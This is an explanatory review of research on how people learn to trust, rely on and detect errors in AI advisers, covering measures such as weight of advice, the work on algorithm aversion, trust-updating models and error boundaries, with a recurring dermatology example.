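# How people learn from AI advice, and which cognitive factors the design of AI assistance must model

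## What does a person learn when working with an AI adviser?

An AI adviser gives a person a recommendation, prediction or piece of information, and the person makes the decision. Doctors and staff in finance, procurement and human resources use AI advisers, and they usually use the same one many times. Psychologists and computer scientists study what people learn from this repeated use and where the learning goes wrong.

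A dermatologist might examine photographs of moles with an AI adviser that labels each mole benign or malignant, and then decide whether to order a biopsy. After some months with the same adviser, the doctor may know more about the task, such as which borders and colours go with melanoma. The doctor may also know more about the adviser, including how often it is right and on which kinds of mole it fails. And the doctor may have a better idea of their own ability, meaning how often they would be right alone.

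A single case seldom shows why a person and an AI adviser disagree. Suppose the adviser labels a mole malignant, the doctor would have called it benign, and no biopsy follows. The adviser may be poor, the doctor may be poor, or the mole may be impossible to classify from a photograph. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants could hand questions about grammar, travel and images to an AI, and they saw the correct answer after every trial. Without those answers, the researchers could not have told whether participants had changed their belief about the AI or were unsure about the difficulty of the question or their own accuracy. Participants also need the answers to tell these explanations apart. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to the quality of their adviser only when they learned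 the correct answers.

People can learn whether an adviser is more accurate than they are without learning whether its confidence is informative, even when they see the correct answer every time. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, asked participants to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, showed them an artificial adviser's judgement and confidence, and let them revise. Each participant did 54 trials with each of seven advisers and saw the true direction on every trial. Participants then estimated their own accuracy at 55% on average and the advisers' at 56%, when the true figures were 46% and 45%. Although they overestimated both by similar amounts, they could still identify which adviser was better than them and which was worse. But when they rated how informative the advisers' confidence was, their ratings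 did not reliably differ between an adviser whose confidence closely tracked its accuracy and one whose confidence was unrelated to it.

People's understanding of the task, the adviser and themselves can also improve in some respects and worsen in others. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study of medical trainees who had practised with AI advice. When they later worked alone, the trainees were slightly more accurate on some cases but repeated the AI's systematic error on others.

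### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief or attitude about how far they can depend on the AI. Reliance is how far their decision follows its advice. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) explains the distinction with an older framework by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and other factors can intervene between them. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a doctor may follow an adviser they distrust because checking the advice would take an hour that the clinic does not have.

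People who report more trust in an AI are somewhat more likely to follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's answers to a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation was 0.425, so differences in stated trust accounted for about 18% of the differences in following. Surveying staff about their trust in a system is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they use it.

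Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance. Engineers called these misuse and disuse long before modern AI. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of using them.

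### Why a high rate of following shows little

A high rate of agreement between a doctor's decisions and the advice doesn't show that the doctor is using the advice well. Suppose the doctor and the adviser are each right on 90% of moles and their errors are unrelated. If the doctor never looks at the advice, they will still agree on 82% of moles, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A doctor who accepts all the advice will agree with it 100% of the time and repeat every one of the adviser's errors.

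Researchers record a person's answer before showing the AI's advice, then record the final answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this two-step procedure. They also found two common ways of scoring the results. The traditional method uses only the advice and the final answer. A newer method, from 2023, counts a case only if the first answer and the advice disagreed and one of them was right.

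| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional scoring | Scoring by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | underreliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | appropriate |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | overreliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | appropriate |
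| right | right | wrong | underreliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted |

The top row shows the trouble with the traditional method. A doctor who would have missed the melanoma alone, and misses it with the adviser's agreement, goes down as overreliant, although the advice may have changed nothing. The newer method avoids this at the price of discarding many cases. It yields two ratios, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out along with the simpler measures:

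- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Both are necessary, because a design change can make people follow advice more often without making them better at telling good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested adding written explanations to advice. People followed correct advice more often with explanations (74.6%) than without (69.9%), and the overall score for appropriate reliance rose. They overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The higher overall score is therefore not evidence that explanations helped people spot wrong advice.

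*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that recording a person's first answer, before they see the AI's advice, also lets researchers calculate how good the decision could have been if the person had combined their own judgment and the advice perfectly. A clinic that displays the advice next to the photograph never collects a first answer, so it cannot calculate this. The experimental evidence is also limited, because the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

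### Weight of advice

Where the answer is a number, people can follow advice part of the way. Suppose the doctor first puts the chance of malignancy at 40%, the adviser's figure is 60%, and the doctor settles on 46%. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that the doctor moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) = (46 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.3

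Zero means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that the person adopted it outright.

*Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* gives the usual statistical argument for how far people should move toward advice. Each estimate is the truth plus some random error, so averaging two estimates cancels part of the error. If the errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is the person's error variance divided by the sum of the person's and the adviser's. That weight is 0.5 when the two are equally accurate, and two thirds when the adviser has half the person's error variance.

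People mostly fall short of this. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. It also found signs of publication bias, which suggest the true figure is lower. The description of the adviser mattered most. The average weight was 0.32 when the description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. Psychologists call the tendency to overweight one's own first estimate egocentric discounting.

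People may discount advice for several reasons at once. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two: people adjust too little from their initial number, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Not knowing who is more accurate seems to be a weaker explanation. In Zonca and colleagues' first experiment, the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so the right average weight on advice was about 0.5, but participants gave it 0.36. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants both accuracies before each block, and participants still gave advice a weight of only 0.35. Discounting also reduces accuracy. With the more accurate adviser in the first experiment, participants' final accuracy was 12 percentage points below what ideal use of the same information would have achieved.

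Much of this research began with human advisers, and not all of it applies to AI. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) reports that people tend to hold past mistakes against an AI adviser more than against a human one.

Weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and researchers usually record a zero when someone moves away from the advice. An average of 0.3 can come from a group in which everyone moves three tenths of the way toward the advice, or from one in which three people in ten adopt it fully and the rest ignore it. The measure also doesn't account for whether the advice was good.

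All of these measures are hard to apply to chatbots. A long conversation may contain no first answer from the person, no single recommendation and no agreed correct answer, and early suggestions can shape how the person frames the question. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes substitutes, such as how much the text is edited between a user's draft and the final version, or whether the user has reached their goal days or weeks later. Most of the precise results so far concern simpler advice.

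### Three measures of how well people do

A hospital cares about a doctor's reliance on AI mainly because it affects how well the doctor decides. Three measures describe this, and none can substitute for the others. Assisted accuracy is how often the doctor is right with the AI, unassisted performance is how well the doctor does the task without it, and the ability to catch errors is how often the doctor rejects the AI's advice when it is wrong.

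If an AI adviser labels 90 of 100 moles correctly, a doctor who always accepts its advice also gets 90 right. A second doctor who catches five of the adviser's ten errors but rejects five of its correct labels has the same assisted accuracy. If a software update made the adviser much worse, the first doctor's accuracy would fall by the same amount as the adviser's, while the second doctor's would fall less because that doctor would still catch half the errors.

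Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, measures the harm from wrong AI advice by comparing people's answers before and after they receive it. In a dermatology dataset, people were right less often after the wrong advice than before it. Because both answers concern the same cases, the difficulty of the cases doesn't explain the drop. In data on judgements about art, people who resisted wrong advice better tended to do worse when the advice was correct. A test that contains only bad advice would therefore reward someone who simply distrusts machines.

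Catching errors in AI advice is partly a skill of its own. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz, 2026) gave 780 employees in Türkiye 24 workplace scenarios with AI recommendations and scored error detection separately. One general factor dominated performance, but error detection was partly distinct from it. Overall performance was generally more closely related to standard cognitive tests than to what people said about themselves and AI, and a person who knows that AI makes mistakes can still miss one.

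Testing people without the AI can show what they have learned, but the results are easy to misread. In a classroom experiment that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss, AI tutoring substantially raised students' scores during practice but produced no detectable gain on a later exam without the AI, so the practice scores would have overstated what the students had learned. However, a doctor who does worse on the day the system is down has not necessarily lost skill, because losing a useful tool can also lower performance. A fair test of skill loss would compare the doctor, working without the tool, with a similar doctor who never had it.

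### What it means to model a cognitive factor

Cognitive factors are patterns in how people think and learn that affect what they do with advice. Examples include egocentric discounting and the habit of accepting advice unchecked. Designers can account for a cognitive factor at three levels, which have very different requirements.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest teaching users where systems fail and stating a model's limits at the start. Such warnings are easy to give and require no data about the user, but information alone may have limited effect. The disclosure in Zonca and colleagues' second experiment reduced participants' overconfidence but did not bring their overall use of advice measurably closer to the ideal.

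Designers can use one fixed design for all users. An interface might require users to give their own answer before it shows the AI's advice, or make them click once more before accepting it. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", steps that make people think before they accept advice, among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance. They found that displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect. A fixed design is based on what helps the average user, so it treats doctors the same however much they check the advice.

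Designers can instead estimate the factor for each person and adapt the system to it. The system then contains a model of the user, which is an explicit estimate of what they believe, how fast they learn or how they will respond. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests a system that adds supporting explanations when a user's trust is low. The reasoning is that explanations push people towards acceptance, which should help someone who is too sceptical and may harm someone who is already too trusting. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an adviser that estimates the probability *p* that a user will accept a recommendation. In simplified form, the expected loss from advising is *p* times the loss if the person follows the advice, plus (1 − *p*) times the loss if they keep their own answer. The system gives advice only when this improves on the person deciding alone by enough to outweigh the drawbacks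 of giving advice.

AI assistance that adapts to the person is much harder to design. Ibrahim and colleagues, drawing on earlier models, describe reliance as depending on how likely people think the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. People update their beliefs about the AI and themselves with every case, so an estimate of the dermatologist's beliefs that was accurate in March may be wrong by June. A warning doesn't have to account for these changes, and neither does a legal duty of oversight that only requires a human to be present, but an adaptive system has to include some model of how the person learns.

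## How do people learn how far to trust an AI adviser?

People usually have some idea of how good an AI adviser is before they use it, and they revise that idea as they see it succeed and fail. Psychologists describe this learning with two quantities. The prediction error is the difference between what a learner expected and what happened, and the learning rate is how far a given prediction error changes the belief. If a laboratory report contradicts the adviser's assessment of a mole, a dermatologist who was sure the adviser was right has a large prediction error, while a colleague who already doubted it has a small one.

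### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Early experiments seemed to conflict on whether people trust algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to act as admissions officers and predict how well business students had done. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same data. Before the main task, one group saw the model's results on 15 students, one saw their own results, one saw both and one saw neither. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

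The model was the better choice because people's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's. But participants who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who had not. The same happened in a second task, predicting how many airline passengers left each US state, even though people's error was almost double the model's. Even participants who had seen the model outperform the human were less likely to choose it than those who had never seen it perform. This difference was clear in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

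Participants were also less forgiving of the model than of themselves. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 without feedback and 2.47 after they had seen their own, larger errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues called this reluctance to use the model "algorithm aversion". It may also lead firms to make worse forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer forecasting errors.

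Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. The advice was the same for everyone and almost exactly right, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. Participants also preferred the algorithm when they forecast the popularity of songs and judged who would find whom attractive.

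The two findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 experiments who had seen no results also chose the algorithm more often than the human. Other researchers had cited the 2015 paper as evidence that people generally dislike algorithms, but it was about how people react after seeing an algorithm make mistakes.

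Logg and colleagues also argue that someone who prefers their own judgement to an algorithm's may just be overconfident. When their participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because in one of the 2015 studies participants chose between the model's predictions and another person's, and seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose the model.

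Experience in a field may also affect how far people trust an algorithm. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. Neither set of experiments tracked trust from one case to the next, so they can't show how people formed their final opinion of the algorithm.

### Learning what the AI's confidence means

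Many AI advisers report how confident they are in each answer, and people can learn to correct for an adviser that is regularly too confident or not confident enough. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI judged to have more dots and how confident it was. They said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

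The AI was right half the time in every condition, but the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy varied. In the standard condition, its confidence was usually above 50% when it was right and below 50% when it was wrong. The confidence level that best separated right from wrong advice was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. In the reversed condition, the AI was more often right when it reported low confidence.

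| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and still accepted 92% of its right ones. Reversed confidence was much harder for participants, and 44% of those in that condition did not get above 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

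Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people translate the AI's reported confidence *c* into their own belief *v* that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Both sides are log odds, which are zero at a probability of 50% and rise as the probability approaches 100%. Baseline trust, *b*, raises or lowers belief in all of the AI's answers. Confidence sensitivity, *w*, is positive if the person believes confident answers more, zero if they ignore the AI's confidence, and negative if they believe confident answers less.

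After each answer, the person updates both terms by the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from research on Pavlovian conditioning. If *g* is 1 when the AI was right and 0 when it was wrong, the prediction error is *g* − *v*, and:

new b = b + (learning rate for b) × (g − v)

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

Participants began with an average *b* of about 0.60 and *w* of about 0.69. Suppose the AI reports 90% confidence. The log odds of 90% are 2.20, so the log odds of the person's belief are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12. They therefore think the AI's answer is about 89% likely to be right. If it turns out to be wrong, the prediction error is −0.89. With a learning rate of 0.18 for both terms, chosen for illustration, *b* falls to 0.44 and *w* to 0.34. The next time the AI reports 90% confidence, the person thinks its answer is only about 76% likely to be right.

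If the AI had been right, the prediction error would have been just 0.11, and the belief would have risen by one percentage point, from 89% to 90%, instead of falling by 13. The learning rate is the same in both cases. After the wrong answer, it takes about five right ones in a row at the same reported confidence to get back to 89%. People could therefore lose trust quickly and regain it slowly even without any special hostility to machines, because an error surprises them more when they expect the AI to be right.

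The wrong answer also makes the person more likely to believe answers the AI gives with low confidence. In the same example, belief in an answer the AI gives with 10% confidence rises from 29% to 43%, because the person now takes the AI's confidence less seriously. A doctor who has seen one confident mistake might therefore become too willing to accept advice that the AI marks as doubtful.

Li and Steyvers estimated separate learning rates for right and wrong answers. The two rates were closer together for the standard AI than for the overconfident and underconfident ones.

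| Group | b, AI right | b, AI wrong | w, AI right | w, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident AI | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Underconfident AI | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Reversed, learned | similar in both reversed groups | similar in both reversed groups | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Reversed, did not learn | similar in both reversed groups | similar in both reversed groups | 0.04 | 0.015 |

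At first, participants in both groups believed an answer the AI gave with 50% confidence about 65% of the time. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed more after wrong answers, and by the end that figure had fallen to about 13%. With the underconfident AI, baseline trust changed more after right answers, and the figure rose to about 92%. Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that reveal most about the AI. That may be right, but their model doesn't explain how participants worked out which outcomes those were, because the researchers fitted the rates at which trust changed separately for each condition.

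In the reversed condition, people who learned ended with a confidence sensitivity of −2.15, and the others ended at 0.01. The second group first believed that a confident AI is usually right. By the end, they had stopped using the AI's confidence but had not begun to use it in reverse.

The task was unusually favourable to learning. The AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have been correct 97% of the time, and participants had nothing else to attend to. Zonca and colleagues' participants, who also had to make their own judgements, did not reliably recognise when confidence was informative. Li and Steyvers also note that their participants saw the correct answer immediately and worked for a single session. A dermatologist may wait days for a laboratory result, and may never get one for a mole that nobody removes.

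### Why stated beliefs often stay the same

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a person's belief changes a little after every answer the AI gives, but the beliefs people report usually stay the same. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the experiment described earlier, in which people could hand questions to an AI. The 240 participants each did ten trials on each of three tasks, 7,200 trials in all. After seeing the outcome of each trial, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, they gave the same number as before.

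Biswas and colleagues compared the reports with a standard Bayesian calculation. It treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier cases, *S*. If the starting belief is *p*, and the AI has since been right *r* times and wrong *f* times, the new belief should be:

(S × p + r) / (S + r + f)

Someone who starts at 70% with the equivalent of ten earlier cases should therefore move to 73% after one right answer and to 64% after one wrong one. The researchers estimated *S* from people's answers to hypothetical questions where they could, and otherwise mostly assumed it was ten.

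They then calculated a slope, which is 1 if reports change on average as much as the calculation requires and 0 if they don't respond. The slope was 0.494 overall, so people seemed to learn about half as much as they should. Among the reports that changed, it was 0.949, so the low average came largely from the many reports that stayed the same rather than from every report changing by half the right amount.

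A person can learn something and still report the same number. Suppose the person who starts at 70% follows the Bayesian calculation exactly but rounds their reports to the nearest ten. After one right answer they believe 73% and still report 70%. After three, they believe 77% and report 80%. The researcher sees no change at first and then a jump of ten points, although the belief rose by two or three points after each answer. People may also leave a slider where it is because they are tired or think a small change isn't worth reporting.

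Rounding also means that the slope of 0.949 isn't evidence that people learn almost perfectly once they start. The slope leaves out occasions when a belief should have moved and the report didn't, and a rounded report that does move can overstate the change in belief. Biswas and colleagues make the more general point that selecting the reports that changed can't measure an underlying learning rate, although it can describe the data.

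Some people probably did fail to learn. Some participants never changed their reports in 30 trials, although the results they saw differed from their beliefs about as much as other participants' results did. Both groups' reports started about 30 percentage points away from the AI's true accuracy. By the end, the reports that never changed were still 30 points away, while the other participants' were 21 points away.

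Personal characteristics, such as knowledge of AI or a general tendency to trust automation, did not predict which sets of reports stayed the same. But reports were more likely to change when the outcome was further from the stated belief, as prediction-error learning would suggest. Designers who ask users to rate their trust after every case should still expect many identical answers, and can't assume they all reflect stubbornness.

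### Losing and regaining trust

Reliance can reveal changes that people don't report. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display, saw a machine's recommendation, and could then revise their estimates. They saw the true proportion after every trial. The recommendations began very accurate, became much less accurate, and then returned to their original accuracy.

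| Phase | Average error of first estimate | Average error of advice | Average error of final estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 |
| Inaccurate advice | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 |
| Accurate advice again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 |

The weight of advice recovered only about half of what it had lost. Participants' initial estimates had improved by the last phase, so they needed advice slightly less, but this doesn't explain the change. Their final estimates were worse than in the first phase, even though their initial estimates and the advice were at least as good.

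The formula for combining independent estimates gives a best weight for the advice of roughly 0.95 in the two accurate phases and a little under 0.3 in the inaccurate one. Participants were close to the best weight in the inaccurate phase, so losing trust after the errors was sensible. Their estimates suffered because they gave good advice far too little weight, which they did from the beginning and to a greater degree after the bad phase.

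Love and colleagues suggest why trust is easier to lose than to regain. Someone who trusts the machine expects its recommendations to be close to the truth, so a single large miss contradicts that expectation. Someone who distrusts it expects a mix of good and bad recommendations, so a good one is consistent with what they already believe. The worked example from Li and Steyvers's model shows the same asymmetry.

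People may grow more tolerant of an AI system's errors as they become familiar with it. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a doctoral thesis from December 2025, found this using laboratory experiments, including one with four sessions over two weeks, and interviews with logistics staff who had used an AI planning tool for several years. The thesis warns that this recovery of trust may not always be appropriate, since the system may still be making the same mistakes.

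The evidence on whether early errors do more damage than late ones is weaker. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a research project summary, reports that early errors reduce trust more, even if the AI is accurate afterwards, and that users generally forgive later ones. The thesis similarly found that some first experiences set people's behaviour and lead to temporary overreliance or underreliance. But a student conference abstract published by the Berlin University Alliance found higher trust after an early error than after a late one, and no significant difference in weight of advice.

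The simplest prediction-error model is more consistent with the Berlin result. If a belief moves by a fixed 18% of each prediction error, then after ten trials a mistake by the AI on the first trial has only about a sixth of the effect of a mistake on the tenth. Early mistakes could do more lasting damage only if some other process were involved. People might learn more slowly as they gain experience, or a bad first impression might change how they interpret what follows.

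Biswas and colleagues' data slightly support the idea that learning slows over time. About 37% of reports changed in the first three trials of a task, compared with 29–33% later, but beliefs and feedback also changed over the trials and may explain the drop. When researchers measure trust also matters, because people questioned right after a late error have not yet seen the AI recover. A hospital introducing an AI adviser could reasonably try to keep it from performing poorly in the first week, but these studies can't show how much that would help.

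### Moving part of the way toward advice

People also have to apply their trust in an adviser to particular cases, and many seem to do this by averaging the advice with their own estimate. Love and colleagues compared three accounts of how people respond when advice is far from their first estimate. People might doubt themselves and move a larger share of the distance toward the advice, doubt the machine and move a smaller share, or move the same share however far away the advice is.

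Moving the same share was the most common pattern. It best described 77 of the 89 participants in at least one of the two accurate phases, and 36 in both. Only four people consistently fitted the self-doubt account, and nobody consistently fitted the account in which they doubted the machine. Learning can therefore be quite simple, with people adjusting the share as they see how good the advice is and applying it to the next recommendation.

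The first inaccurate recommendation was much further from the truth than participants had come to expect, but they had not yet seen any evidence that the machine had become worse. The average weight of advice fell only from 0.59 on the previous trial to 0.50, compared with 0.32 across the whole inaccurate phase. Participants therefore lost most of their reliance after seeing the correct answers, not because the advice seemed strange.

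People also seem to revise their estimates partway toward the advice when it is only a verdict. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI then said either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. The study collected 60,252 pairs of initial and revised estimates. People changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a strong belief, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a strong belief.

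Bayes' rule gives a different pattern. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time, whatever the age of the person being judged. Its verdict of "over 21" should move an undecided person from 50% to 80%, a change of 30 points, but someone who starts at 5% to only 17%, a change of 12 points. Kovach and colleagues found that a modified version of Bayes' rule predicted their data less well than rules in which people move part of the way toward a belief that fits the recommendation.

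The AI's agreement had surprisingly little effect. On average, once people thought it at least 62% likely that the person was over 21, hearing the AI agree no longer detectably changed their belief. Agreement from the adviser that was 80% accurate should have raised a 62% belief to 87%. Participants varied widely, and fewer than half individually passed the researchers' test for such a threshold. But the average pattern appeared whether or not people had been told how accurate the AI was. A doctor who ignores an AI's agreement in this way may order further tests that the combined evidence doesn't call for.

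### Does more trust or more distrust help?

Changing how much a person trusts an adviser does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde et al., 2025), 223 dermatologists rated 24 skin lesions from benign to malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. The doctors knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, but were not told the right answers as they went along.

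The doctors made little use of the AI's advice. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor switched to the right answer in only 10% of cases. When the doctor's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept it in 86% of cases. Average accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, although accepting all the advice would have given 79%. The scoring makes the doctors look somewhat more stubborn than they were, because it counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong. For example, a doctor who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" on a malignant lesion was still scored as wrong.

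Küper and colleagues found that doctors who reported more trust in the AI used more of its right advice but rejected less of its wrong advice. The relationship was modest. The paper reports that trust explained 24% and 21% of the differences between doctors on these two measures of appropriate reliance, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The researchers measured trust after the task, so following the AI may have led doctors to report more trust, rather than trust leading them to follow it.

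Even with feedback, people can still accept advice they trust less. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a study in which 59 nurses and nine physicians judged AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients and learned after each one whether the AI had been right. More than half of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants trusted the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted 50% of them. They rejected 16% of the right ones.

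Participants' trust fell by only about half a point in total across the 21 patients, and it fell in just one of the two sets of cases. The study was a small pilot, and Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing decisions as rejections. Even so, participants evidently noticed problems with many recommendations they then accepted. A system that adapts to users' stated trust would have predicted their next decisions wrongly.

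*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested whether encouraging distrust keeps people from accepting too much AI advice. In four experiments, 131 people classified geometric shapes or decided whether images were real. They first worked alone, then on another day worked with what they believed was an AI. Its accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%. One group read neutral information about the AI. The other also read that the AI's errors might be obvious to humans, that their intuition could help them find errors, and that they should remain cautious.

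The warning made almost no difference to how often people accepted advice. Warned participants agreed with 44% of wrong advice and 85% of right advice, compared with 46% and 86% for unwarned participants. Peters and Scharlau also measured how well people distinguished the two categories, using a score that separates this ability from a general preference for one answer. Right advice improved the score by about 1.4 points in the warned group and 1.5 in the unwarned group, so the warning caused a small but fairly clear loss in the benefit of right advice. Any protection it gave against wrong advice was too small to distinguish from no effect.

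More exposure to errors did not help either. Participants performed about as well after the phase with worse advice as before it, so the experience did not put them off good advice or make them better at catching mistakes. The paper's evidence on behaviour is more useful than its evidence on stated trust, which rose after the advice became worse according to the abstract but fell according to the discussion.

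The experiment tested only a mild warning, shown once, before participants started, so other ways of encouraging doubt may still work. Peters and Scharlau mention another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen throughout reduced overreliance. But the warning in their own experiment gave participants no way to tell which answers to doubt. A dermatologist who becomes more suspicious of every recommendation will catch more of the adviser's errors only by also rejecting more of its correct advice, unless they have learned which kinds of mole it gets wrong.

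## What do people need to see to learn when the AI is wrong?

People who know how often an AI adviser is wrong can decide whether to use it, but to override it at the right moments, they need to know which cases it gets wrong. Suppose an adviser labels 90 of 100 moles correctly and a dermatologist working alone would label 75 correctly. If the dermatologist knows only these two figures, she does best by accepting every label, and gets 90 right. Now suppose that all ten of the adviser's errors are among 20 moles on palms and soles, while the dermatologist is equally accurate on every kind of mole. If she knows this, she can accept the adviser's labels on the other 80 moles and judge these 20 herself, and will get 95 right.

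Whether people can learn when the adviser is wrong depends on the pattern of its errors and on what people see after each decision. If the errors were random, there would be no pattern to learn.

### Error boundaries

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines an AI's error boundary as the division between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. A person's mental model of the AI includes their own version of this boundary, based on the features they can see. They may expect errors in too many cases or too few. If an AI fails on small circles, someone who distrusts it on all small shapes will reject good advice about other small shapes, and someone who distrusts it only on small red circles will accept bad advice about small blue ones.

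The researchers tested how people learn such boundaries with a simulated assembly line. Participants judged whether each passing object was defective, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. They could accept the recommendation or press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. They earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice, so accepting was worthwhile only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The rule for what counted as defective was random, so participants could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed.

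Participants' choices improved with practice, but the learning could be uneven. Marvin failed on small circles. One participant first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, learned about those, and slipped again on a red one before making the right choice every time. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45, although Marvin's errors depended on only two features, size and shape.

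Bansal and colleagues found that participants earned more when Marvin's error boundary was simple, for example when it failed only on red squares rather than on both red squares and small circles. Earnings generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because participants had more possible patterns to consider.

Unpredictable errors were the hardest to learn from. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects in one region and never outside it, more participants chose correctly over time. When it failed on 85% of the objects inside the region and 15% of those outside, the share choosing correctly stayed close to half. The payments may explain part of this. Accepting advice outside the region earned an average of only 1 cent in that condition, compared with 4 cents when all the errors were inside the region, so participants gained little by learning the boundary. Each condition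 had only 25 participants, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter, so the results may overstate how well ordinary users learn.

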